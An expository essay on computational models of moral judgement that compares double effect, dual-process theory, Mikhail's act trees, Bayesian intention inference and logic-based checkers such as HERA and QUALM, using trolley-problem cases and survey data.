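# Computational models of moral permissibility and of intuitive and deliberative moral judgement

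## What is being modelled: permissible actions and two kinds of moral thinking

A computational model of moral judgement is a program or set of equations that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on what someone in it may do, or a prediction of the verdict people will give. Researchers have built such models from logical rules, causal diagrams, learning algorithms, statistics and language models. Much of this research draws on older work in moral philosophy about which actions are permissible and why, and in psychology about how people reach their verdicts and how much they rely on intuition and on deliberation.

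In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, the computer scientists Ari Saptawijaya and Luís Moniz Pereira set out to show what logic programming could contribute to machine ethics, the attempt to give artificial agents some capacity for moral decisions. In logic programming, a computer derives conclusions from facts and if-then rules. Saptawijaya and Pereira focused on moral permissibility and the "dual-process model" of moral judgement.

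### Permissible, required, forbidden

An action is permissible if it is not morally forbidden. It need not be the best action available, and the agent may have no duty to do it. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger is permissible on almost any moral view, but on most views it is not a duty.

Consequentialism leaves very little room for actions that are permitted but not required. Consequentialists judge an action by the state of affairs it brings about, and utilitarians are consequentialists who identify the good with welfare. If the right action is whichever one produces the most good, then the best option is required and everything else is forbidden, so the agent has a choice only when options tie for best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists this among the standard complaints against consequentialism. Some consequentialists reply by requiring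 only a certain level of good, but they then have to say what that level is.

Deontologists judge choices by whether they conform to moral norms such as duties and rights. They hold that a person may do something even though an alternative would have better results, and that some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) reserve the word "constraint" for restrictions of this second kind that do not stem from special relationships to others. The usual example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Killing the healthy patient would leave more people alive, but a constraint against killing rules it out.

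On the familiar deontological view, an agent may not kill one person in a way that a constraint forbids, even to prevent five other people from committing the same kind of killing. Programming the constraint as a very large penalty implements a different theory, because a machine that minimises the total number of killings would commit the one to prevent the five. Deontologists disagree about whether constraints can ever be overridden. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person to be absolute. Other deontologists let catastrophe override it, and anyone programming their view has to decide how bad a catastrophe must be.

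### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

Researchers test most models in this field on the same three cases, which derive from work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, there is no side track, and the bystander stands on a bridge beside a large man. Pushing him onto the track will kill him, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. In Loop, the bystander can again divert the trolley, but the side track curves back towards the five. Diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a man on the side track and his body stops it.

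The usual verdicts are that diverting the trolley in Switch is permissible and pushing the man in Footbridge is not. The verdict on Loop is less settled, though Saptawijaya and Pereira report that most philosophers consider diverting the trolley permissible there.

The largest set of lay answers comes from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, who put all three cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The 51% fits poorly with the textbook verdict on Footbridge, but the visitors were volunteers, and among the 20,000 or so who filled in a survey about themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. Awad and colleagues also point to evidence that people born after 1990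 accept Footbridge-style sacrifices more often than earlier generations. For a model meant to reproduce what people think, the ordering of the cases seems a much more reliable target than the majority verdict on Footbridge.

The website asked what the bystander "should" do, which leaves open whether a yes means "may" or "must". Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, separated the two by randomly assigning 100 American participants to one of two questions about Switch. Of those asked whether diverting the trolley was morally acceptable, 70% said yes, compared with 36% of those asked whether it was morally required. In a follow-up with an empty side track, 92% said the bystander was required to divert, so a reluctance to call anything required does not explain the gap. In another version, with one person on each track, only 28% found it acceptable to swap one death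 for the other, although a utilitarian should be indifferent between them. The samples were small, but the differences were large. Most people's answers therefore do not fit utilitarianism even in Switch, which many researchers treat as the model case of utilitarian thinking. A program that outputs only "divert" or "do not divert" cannot represent whether people think diverting is permitted or required.

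### Double effect

The best-known explanation of the difference between Switch and Footbridge is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Its core is a distinction between harm as a means, which helps bring about the agent's goal, and harm as a side effect, which the agent foresees but which does no work in reaching the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a formulation that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. On Mangan's version, a person may do something with a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold:

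1. The action is in itself good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

All four conditions plausibly hold in Switch. Throwing a switch is harmless in itself, the bystander aims to save the five, and saving five lives is a grave enough reason for an act that kills one person. The third condition holds because turning the trolley away saves the five, and would do so even if the side track were empty. Footbridge has the same numbers but fails the third condition, because the five survive only because the trolley hits the man. It arguably fails the second as well, since the bystander's plan includes the collision.

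A common misreading drops the fourth condition, which would make any harm permissible as long as the agent foresees it but does not intend it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. In weaker versions of the doctrine, harm as a means is not always wrong but needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

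In Loop, the trolley would come round and kill the five if the man's body did not stop it, so his being hit is a means, and diverting the trolley is impermissible by the third condition. Many people judge it permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate their judgement. It distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. The bystander in Loop would not divert the trolley unless the man were there to stop it, and so acts because the man will be hit. On Kamm's account, the action would be impermissible only if the bystander acted in order to hit the man, and that does not follow from acting because he will be hit.

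Philosophers dispute whether double effect explains the verdicts. John Mikhail takes the contrast between the cases as proof that people implicitly apply the means and side-effect distinction. Thomson came to think that the bystander in Switch may not divert the trolley either, in which case there is less to explain. A more awkward objection, especially for programmers, is that people's moral judgements may affect what they think an agent intended. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many readers will want to say that this person intended the workman's death, though they would call the death in Switch a side effect and the tracks and causes are arranged the same way in both cases. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that disapproval makes people more likely to call a result intentional. If so, a program that computes a moral verdict from the input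 "intended" or "merely foreseen" may have the steps in the wrong order.

### Greene's two claims

Double effect is a principle about actions. Dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed with colleagues, is about the people who judge them. Automatic processes are fast, effortless and unconscious; controlled processes are slow and effortful and involve explicit thought. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, one of the theory's critics, breaks it into two claims:

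- Automatic processing produces deontological judgements.
- Controlled processing produces utilitarian judgements.

Greene's two claims, that deontological judgements usually come from automatic processes and that utilitarian ones usually come from deliberation, are independent. If all moral judgement were automatic, the first could still be true but the second would be false. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, although writers on the subject often treat it as if it were. Because both claims are about what usually causes a judgement, a single deontological verdict reached by careful thought would refute neither. Greene means them to apply to moral judgement in general, but most of the experiments behind them used trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and the results are mixed even for those.

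In these claims, "deontological" and "utilitarian" are labels for verdicts, not for the processes that produce them. A deontological judgement fits duties, rights or constraints, such as refusing to push the man. A utilitarian judgement fits producing the best total outcome, such as pushing him. Kahane's example is a person who feels both a duty to save lives and a duty not to harm the innocent, weighs them, and concludes that the duty to save is stronger in this case and pushing is permissible. An experimenter records a utilitarian judgement, even though many deontologists recommend weighing duties against each other, and a strict utilitarian has only one duty and nothing to weigh it against. Intuition can also produce a utilitarian judgement, as when most people find it obvious that one should lie to prevent a murder.

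Kahane also warns against equating automatic with emotional. Judging that a sentence is ungrammatical is automatic and involves no particular feeling, while being torn between two bad options is an emotion that arises only during effortful thought. Saptawijaya and Pereira conflate these distinctions by describing the two sides as a "cognitive" and an "affective" system, but they consider two accounts of how the systems interact. In Greene's account, the systems compete. In the other, which they take from Ron Mallon and Shaun Nichols, moral rules and emotion together produce the refusal in Footbridge, and a person may be following a rule without being able to state it. To model competition, a modeller needs two sources of verdicts and a way to settle conflicts between them, whereas on the collaborative account the quick response may already contain a rule like double effect.

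### Three aims and three levels

A model of moral permissibility or moral judgement can aim to state a moral theory exactly, to predict human judgements, or to guide an artificial agent. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), treat these as distinct but connected lines of research. Each aim needs its own test. An exact statement of a theory succeeds if it returns the verdicts that follow from the theory, including the unwelcome ones. A predictive model succeeds if it predicts people's answers to cases that are new to it. A model that guides an agent succeeds if the agent acts as it should, which somebody has to decide on moral grounds.

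A model that succeeds at one of these can fail at another. A program that applied Mangan's conditions perfectly would forbid diverting the trolley in Loop, so it would mispredict most of the answers on Awad and colleagues' website. Similarly, a model that predicts people's judgements accurately may be unsuitable for guiding action. A German commission set up in 2016 to consider the ethics of autonomous vehicles ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom a car should save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A car that followed an accurate model of public opinion would therefore break the commission's rule.

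David Marr, who studied vision, held that one has to understand an information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is the problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds prices because addition is how prices ought to combine. The middle level is the algorithm and the way it represents its inputs, such as decimal digits that it adds from the right, carrying as it goes. The bottom level is the physical parts that run the algorithm, such as cogs or transistors. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies these levels to machine ethics.

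In the trolley cases, Marr's top level is the mapping from a described situation to a verdict. Double effect belongs at this level because it specifies which actions are permissible but not how anyone works this out. Dual-process theory is mainly a claim about the algorithm, and researchers have looked for support for it at the physical level, in brain scans. Two programs might agree on every case even if one checks whether harm is used as a means and the other looks up stored answers. Agreement with human verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how people think unless other data, such as response times, distinguish the candidate algorithms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that not everyone in cognitive science accepts Marr's division, and that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and physical realisation.

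### Choosing theories that fit the tool

Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Significant moral facets amenable to logic programming*, say they chose their themes by searching moral philosophy and psychology for viewpoints "close to LP-based reasoning" (LP stands for logic programming). They found double effect, triple effect and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an action is permissible if principles allowing it could be justified to everyone affected. They also found the dual-process model and work on counterfactual thinking, which is reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. In their later chapter, they say they want to show that logic programming can express these viewpoints, with results that match the literature, and that they are not defending the viewpoints or trying to resolve the dilemmas.

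The selection is reasonable for that purpose, since a demonstration that a tool can do something may use whatever material suits it. But it favours a certain kind of ethics. Marr observed that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. If-then rules bring out principles, exceptions and yes-or-no verdicts, so they suit double effect very well. They are less suited to representing the fact that people accept the sacrifice in Loop a little less often than in Switch, or how a person comes to see a death as intended in the first place. They also capture only part of contractualism. Saptawijaya and Pereira can represent a principle and its exceptions, but they acknowledge that they have modelled only an informal kind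 of argument, and the exchange of reasons between people is central to Scanlon's view.

The selection also limits what a match with the literature can show. For the trolley cases, Saptawijaya and Pereira count a decision as appropriate if it agrees with what most people said in an earlier survey, whose authors had used double effect to explain the answers. A program with double effect written into it should reproduce those answers. If it does, that is evidence that the program works correctly, but very little evidence that people reason by such rules.

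Researchers outside logic programming have also traditionally modelled moral cognition as adherence to a fixed ethical theory, written as static rules or as a function that assigns values to outcomes. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) criticise this tradition in *Bounded Morality*. They would start from the limits on how many beings a thinker can take into account and how far it can follow the ways their interests interact. On that approach, ethical theories are strategies that work well under different demands, and how easily a theory can be written as rules is irrelevant to whether a modeller should include it.

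## How a described case becomes causes, effects and intentions

Applying double effect to Switch requires knowing what caused what, which effects were good or bad, and what the bystander intended. The story is a few sentences about a trolley, some people and a switch. It includes very little of this information, so the reader or programmer has to work out the rest.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail bases his theory of moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Speakers can recognise a new sentence as ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people similarly judge actions permissible or impermissible by applying unconscious and at least partly innate rules, which he calls a moral grammar. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* explains that he wants principles that mechanically generate every possible moral intuition and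 assign a structural description to each case, rather than just a list of people's verdicts.

Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, presents an early experiment in which 40 people gave sharply different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. He also quotes a participant who called the reaction "intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable". If people cannot report the rule, the theorist has to infer it from the verdicts, and from what a reader must have worked out in order to reach them. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, breaks that work into five steps:

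1. Timing. The reader picks out the events and puts them in order.
2. Causes. The reader breaks the verbs down, so that killing someone becomes causing their death, and fills in causes that the story leaves out. Nobody needs to be told that throwing a man off a bridge involves touching him.
3. Good and bad effects. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Intentions. The reader assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect. That effect becomes the end, whatever leads to it becomes a means, and anything else is a side effect.
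5. Legal character. The reader classifies some of the events as wrongs, such as battery (harmful or unwanted contact) and homicide.

The result is an "act tree", a diagram with the agent's plan as its trunk and the side effects as branches. Mikhail's trees for the two main cases are as follows:

- In Switch, the trunk runs from throwing the switch, through turning the trolley, to preventing it from killing the five. A branch leaves the trunk where the trolley turns. Along it the trolley hits the man, which is a battery, and his death follows, which is a homicide.
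- In Footbridge, the trunk runs from touching the man, through throwing him and causing the trolley to hit him, to preventing it from killing the five. Each of the three steps before the end is a battery. Only the homicide is on a branch.

Mikhail assigns times to the events, which help distinguish means from side effects. In Switch, the five are out of danger as soon as the trolley turns, before it reaches the man, so hitting him cannot be what saves them. In Footbridge, the trolley hits the man before the five are safe. His death is a side effect in both trees, because even in Footbridge saving the five requires his body to stop the trolley but does not require him to die. Mikhail therefore attributes the difference in verdicts to battery, which is a means in Footbridge and a side effect in Switch. He needs only two legal rules to get the usual verdicts. One prohibits intentional battery,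 and the other, the principle of double effect, can excuse a battery that is a side effect.

Act trees are hypotheses about how people mentally represent actions. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) developed linguistic probes to test these hypotheses.

The fourth step involves a guess, because the same causes fit both a bystander who wants to save five people and foresees one death, and a bystander who wants the one man dead and foresees that five others will live. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, tested which of the two motives readers assume. They gave 169 adults one of three versions of Switch. When the story stated no motive, 59 of 60 readers thought the bystander threw the switch to save the five, almost the same proportion as when the story stated that motive. When the story said he wanted to kill the man, 49%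 of readers called the action permissible, compared with 72% when it stated no motive. Levine and colleagues add that Molly Crockett's account of moral judgement, which relies on learned action values, needs the same presumption of good intentions.

They also point out a difficulty for their own result, which is that saving five people at the expense of one is itself a clue to the agent's intention, because someone who wanted deaths could have let the trolley run on. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that included cases in which the agent diverts the trolley from one person onto two or five. People were still more likely to say that he acted to save than to kill, but they suspected a wish to kill more often than when he saved more lives than he took. So the presumption of good intent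 does not come from the numbers alone, although the numbers can weaken it.

### Intention as a test on a diagram

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues replace Mikhail's presumption with a calculation. They describe a case as an influence diagram, a network with three kinds of node: decisions, states of the world, and utilities, which record how much the agent values what happens. In Switch, the decision to throw the switch determines which track the trolley takes. The track determines whom the trolley hits, which determines who dies, and the deaths determine the utilities. Saving the five is worth 5, and killing the one is worth −1.

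A policy σ is a choice for every decision node. The model gives each policy an expected utility by adding up the utility U of each possible outcome ζ, weighted by how probable the outcome is under that policy:

EU(σ) = Σ P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ)

The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, σ*. To find out what the agent intends, the model deletes nodes from the diagram and recomputes the best policy. A set of nodes belongs to the intention if the nodes have the values that the agent foresees under σ*, deleting them changes the best policy, and no smaller set meets both of these conditions. Saptawijaya and Pereira's logic programs apply a similar counterfactual test to the harm.

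If the nodes for the man on the side track are deleted from the Switch diagram, the agent still throws the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. If the nodes for the five are deleted, the agent leaves the switch alone, because the model applies a small penalty to any departure from doing nothing. The agent therefore intends to save them. In Loop, the trolley stops because it hits the man, so the agent's policy changes if the hit is deleted, but not if only his death is deleted. On this analysis, the agent in Loop intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

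The test also covers plans with more than one step. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a trolley heading for one person, a side track with five people on it, and a second switch that leads from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, so it looks permissible only if the agent also intends to throw the second. The model includes that later action in the agent's intention.

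Observers rarely know what an agent wants, so the model also runs the planning backwards. It starts with assumptions about the agent's desires and norms, works out what an agent with those values would intend, and keeps the combinations that would have produced the observed action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination given the action is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the action given that combination.

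The starting assumptions include a low probability that the agent wants people dead and a 55% chance that he thinks loved ones matter more than strangers. If he does, his brother matters as much to him as 30 strangers.

Permissibility is then a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1. With p for the probability that the agent intended harm, and d for lives saved minus lives lost, the formula is:

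permissibility = 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3d))

In a case with five people saved and one killed, d is 4. If p is 0.1, the formula gives a permissibility of about 0.80. If p rises to 0.5, permissibility falls to 0.31, although the same people live and die.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online. All the stories used the simple side track, with 11 combinations of one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether the agent threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to spare those on the main track. They then used a slider to show whether they thought he believed in valuing all lives equally or only loved ones. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. A version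 that used three parameters instead of five for the agent's values and the weighting still reached 0.95.

The fit is very good, but the experiment varied numbers and kinship, not whether the harm was a means or a side effect. For the Loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show only that the model's prediction is in the right direction. They also do not report a test on cases left out of the fitting.

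Levine and colleagues' results allow a rough independent check of the formula. In their bad-motive version of Switch, 67% of readers thought the bystander acted to kill the man. With p at 0.67, the formula predicts that about 21% of people will call the action permissible, but 49% did. For the version with no stated motive, it predicts 86%, and 72% did. The predicted drop is 65 percentage points, and the actual drop was 23. The comparison is loose, partly because Levine and colleagues made readers choose between two motives, which may have exaggerated how many believed in the bad one. Even so, 0.8 looks like too much weight for intention, and many people seem to accept that an action can be permissible even when someone does it for a terrible reason.

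### Does the verdict come first?

Both models first infer an intention from the facts, then derive a verdict from that intention. The fit of 0.97 cannot confirm that order, because the same people answered the questions about permissibility and intention. Those who disapproved of sending a trolley at two people to save one may, for that reason, have suspected that the person who sent it wanted to kill.

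Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment is the standard evidence for the reverse order. Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to raise profits. The chairman learns that the programme will also harm the environment in one version of the story, and help it in the other. In both versions, he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of the people who read the harm version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help version said that he helped it intentionally.

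The node-deletion test has trouble accounting for this finding. If the environment is removed from the diagram, the chairman still approves the programme in both versions, so the model classes both the harm and the help as side effects. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, groups theories by how they explain such findings. "Information models" hold that causes and mental states shape moral judgements. "Biased information models" hold that an earlier, less explicit moral judgement shapes how people perceive those causes and mental states. Guglielmo notes that the two are not strictly incompatible, since influence could run both ways.

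One way to keep the order is to distinguish "intended" from "intentional". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, allow that an agent can bring about a foreseen effect intentionally without intending it. They asked participants what the agent acted "in order to" achieve, while Knobe asked whether the agent brought about an effect intentionally.

The distinction protects the model only if the people who supply its inputs also make that distinction. If a programmer asks ordinary people whether a harm was "intentional", their answers will already reflect some disapproval.

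Another reply is that the asymmetry reflects sensible inference. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo proposed in 2010 that breaking a norm reveals more about a person than conforming to one. Many people who don't care about the environment would approve a programme that happens to help it, but approving one despite the harm takes a particular kind of indifference. On this view, people use norms as evidence about minds, and they don't have to judge the chairman first.

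Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, took a more direct approach by removing the moral content from the cases. In one of their original stories, a driver rushing five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff. In the matching story, a driver rushing to the theatre knocks a rock off it. Nobody disapproves of dislodging a rock, so disapproval cannot affect what people think the driver caused or intended. Cushman and Young found that the distinction between means and side effects still influenced non-moral judgements, and that it affected moral judgement through the intentions people attributed. This supports the view that people judge intention before reaching a moral verdict, for the contrast that matters in trolley cases. It does not explain away Knobe's result, which compares one side effect with another.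 It also counts against Mikhail's view that a specifically moral rule refers to means and side effects, because the distinction seems to have its effect earlier, in ordinary thinking about what people are doing.

In a weaker kind of feedback, the badness of an outcome affects the intention people infer before they judge the action. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference" from outcome to mind. Mikhail's sequence allows for it, because readers in his model label effects good or bad before they assign intentions. But his presumption of innocence makes people less ready to see a bad effect as intended, which is the opposite of Knobe's effect.

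Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, builds the feedback into the equations. The theory, which the psychologist Kurt Gray developed with colleagues, holds that people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. Varshney writes A for the agent's perceived intentionality, P for the victim's vulnerability, H for how far the action causes harm, S for the suffering that results and W for wrongness. Leaving out the background terms, the main equations are:

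S = f(P, H) and W = f(A, S)

So far this is a one-way model. Varshney then adds a link from suffering back to intention:

A_inferred = g(valence(S), A)

Valence here represents whether the outcome was good or bad, and a bad outcome raises the inferred intentionality. This reproduces the direction of Knobe's result, but Varshney does not specify g closely enough to predict Knobe's 82% and 23%, and offers no new evidence for the theory. The equations also have no separate terms for means and side effects. They could distinguish Footbridge from Switch only through A, which somebody has to estimate beforehand.

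### Personal force

Suppose the man on the footbridge is standing on a trapdoor, and the bystander can drop him onto the track by throwing a switch. His body is still the means of stopping the trolley, so double effect forbids this just as it forbids pushing him. But in a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, about 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, while around 60% approved of using the trapdoor, whether the bystander was near the man or far away. The researchers attributed the difference to "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim, and found that it mattered only when the harm was a means.

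Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries, with more than 27,000 participants, and published the results in 2022 as *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. Personal force lowered approval in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. In the Western group, its effect again depended on whether the harm was a means. The evidence for this in the other two groups was inconclusive and varied with the rules for excluding participants.

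Neither Mikhail's rules nor Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' formula gives personal force any weight of its own. The push and trapdoor cases have the same influence diagram in every respect the formula uses. Mikhail's tree records the touching and throwing as extra batteries, and he could make their number matter, but his rule depends only on whether a battery is a means.

Leaving out personal force is a large failure in a model meant to predict people's answers. The trapdoor raised approval by nearly 30 percentage points, about three times the gap between Switch and Loop on Awad and colleagues' website. The omission is correct in a model meant to state double effect exactly, because personal force is not part of the doctrine. Whether a machine that has to act should consider personal force still needs to be argued. It is hard to see why the use of muscles should make a killing impermissible,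 although a willingness to push people off bridges may be a sign of bad character.

Dismissing personal force creates a problem for defenders of double effect, though. Much of the resistance to pushing the man disappears when a trapdoor drops him instead, even though he is still used as a means. Footbridge is therefore weaker evidence that people follow double effect than it appears when compared only with Switch.

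### Who writes the description

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' diagram for Loop, hitting the man and killing him are separate nodes. The bystander intends the hit, so the model can explain why people approve of Loop less than Switch only if the modeller counts a hit as harm. If only death counted as harm, the two cases would get the same score. Merging nodes can cause a larger error. If a programmer draws Switch with a single node for "the trolley takes the side track and kills the man", deleting that node removes the only way to save the five. The best policy then changes, and the program classifies the killing as intended, even though the events are the same as in a diagram with separate nodes. Philosophers call a version of this the problem of closeness, the question of how closely an effect must be connected to what someone intends for it to count as intended too.

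Mikhail's trees depend on similar choices. Contact is a battery only if the person has not agreed to it, and the story does not specify whether the man on the bridge would agree. Readers assume that he wants to live, which is surely right, but someone has to make that judgement about him before the rule against battery can apply.

Dyadic morality depends most on how people perceive a case. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* treats harm as something people perceive intuitively rather than an objective fact they reach by reasoning. Varshney adds that people disagree because they perceive agents, victims and causes differently, while the computation is the same for everyone. If so, the equations explain none of the disagreement. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, would assign different levels of vulnerability to the fetus, and the same equations would then produce different verdicts.

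Experimenters usually settle a case's causes, effects and intentions in advance. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) point out that moral psychologists have traditionally used short written stories that state what the protagonist did and thought. Guglielmo similarly notes that studies may state an agent's beliefs and desires, but people outside the laboratory have to infer them, and what they learn about one often affects what they conclude about another.

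People used to have to translate a described case into causes, effects and intentions before a program could judge it. *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) said that nobody knew how to program human moral sensitivities because there was no general theory of thinking, and that even a sentence about a trolley and a footbridge activates a whole set of concepts in the reader's brain. Varshney now proposes using language models to tag the agents, victims and causes in a story and estimate the degree of each. A user could add a description of a persona to steer the estimates, and choosing that persona would then be part of describing the case.

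Automatic descriptions can also change with the format of the input. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated dilemmas in which they could independently vary personal force, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and benefit to the agent. They gave AI models the same dilemmas as text and as pictures containing the text. With text, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B would choose to act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The models could read the words in the pictures almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain the difference.

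## The doctrine of double effect as a rule a machine can check

Once someone has written down the causes, effects and intentions in a case, a computer can check them against the doctrine of double effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) does this with a logic that has operators for belief, obligation and intention. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library that evaluates actions in causal models. Saptawijaya and Pereira's logic programming system, QUALM, works out whether an agent would still have reached its goal if the harm had not occurred.

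All three give the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge if the programmer describes those cases in the way the test expects. They cover different amounts of the doctrine, as a comparison with Mangan's four conditions shows:

| Mangan's condition | Event calculus (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | HERA | QUALM's counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is not wrong in itself | There is no proof that the act is forbidden | The act's own utility is at least zero | Not checked |
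| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | The agent intends a good effect, and there is no proof that it intends a bad one | The agent's listed intentions include a good consequence and no bad one | Not checked; the programmer supplies the goal |
| The harm is not the means | The good effect still follows after deleting every statement about those harmed | The good consequence still holds after switching off the harm | The agent still reaches the goal after switching off the harm |
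| There is a proportionate reason | Net utility exceeds a chosen threshold | The utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than zero | Not checked |

### Proving what the agent intends

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord build on the event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true over time. They add operators for mental states because ordinary logic lets a reasoner swap two names for the same thing, which can lead to false conclusions about what someone believes. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If knowledge is an ordinary predicate, replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" proves that she does know it, which is a contradiction.

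To find out whether a bad effect is a means, they take every person and object that the description of the effect names and delete every statement that mentions any of them. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. (The printed formula subtracts the wrong set of statements, but the explanation around it makes the idea clear.)

They simulated Switch and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five. A death had a utility of −1, everything else had 0, and the threshold was 0.5. Each case took fewer than 40 formulas. When the program deletes the man on the side track from Switch, the trolley can still turn away from the two people. When it deletes the man on the bridge from Footbridge, nothing stops the trolley. Pushing him therefore fails the condition on means, though it meets all the others.

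The program also proves that the agent intends to save the two, but only because the programmers wrote in an obligation to save them and a rule that turns a known obligation into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method needs access to an agent's intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, and only the other complies with the doctrine. The cars' utilities aren't enough to tell them apart, because an agent may value something highly without intending it. Most people, for example, value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it. They consider verification impossible if a system reveals only its inputs and outputs. A system could report its own intentions, but the check would then depend on those reports being truthful.

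Two of their other choices have odd results. The first is to sum utility over every moment up to a time horizon. A longer horizon can make the proportionality condition easier to meet, although they describe it as giving a stronger version of the doctrine. For example, an action with a net benefit of 1 at each moment fails a threshold of 5 if the horizon is three moments away and passes if it is ten away. The second is to count an action as not forbidden when there is no proof that it is forbidden, so the program permits an action that the programmer forgot to prohibit. In a logic this expressive, the search for a proof that does not exist may also never end.

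They leave out one further condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

### HERA's causal models

A HERA model contains the available actions, their possible consequences, an equation for each consequence, the agent's intentions for each action, and utilities. Everything except the utilities is a matter of yes or no, so the program can evaluate the conditions directly without searching for proofs. For Switch, the equations are:

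- one_dies := throw
- five_die := not throw

One death has a utility of −1 and five deaths have a utility of −5, while the survival of one person has a utility of +1 and the survival of five has a utility of +5. The agent intends to throw the switch and to prevent the five deaths.

In HERA, one thing causes another if both are true and forcing the first to be false would make the second false. Forcing "one_dies" to be false has no effect on the five, because their equation depends only on the switch. The man's death is therefore not a means. The direct consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4, the intention is good, and the act is neutral in itself, so throwing the switch is permissible.

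Lindner and colleagues contrast this with a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise by telling him that the robot will go to the junkyard if he does not. His false belief has a utility of −1, but it motivates him to exercise, and the exercise leads to health, which has a utility of +5. The lie is impermissible because the false belief is a means to his health. It would still be impermissible if his health had a utility of +5,000, because the condition on means is absolute. HERA therefore cannot express the weaker versions of double effect, which sometimes permit harm as a means.

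HERA's proportionality condition, by contrast, is very lenient. Killing four people as a side effect of saving five passes, since 5 − 4 is more than zero. If there is also a third track with nobody on it, HERA still permits sending the trolley at the man, because it evaluates only that action's consequences and doesn't compare them with the alternatives. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold doesn't compare alternatives either. QUALM's counterfactual test doesn't weigh benefits against harms, but an earlier program that Saptawijaya and Pereira describe adds a separate step that ranks the remaining options by the number of deaths, so it would choose the empty track.

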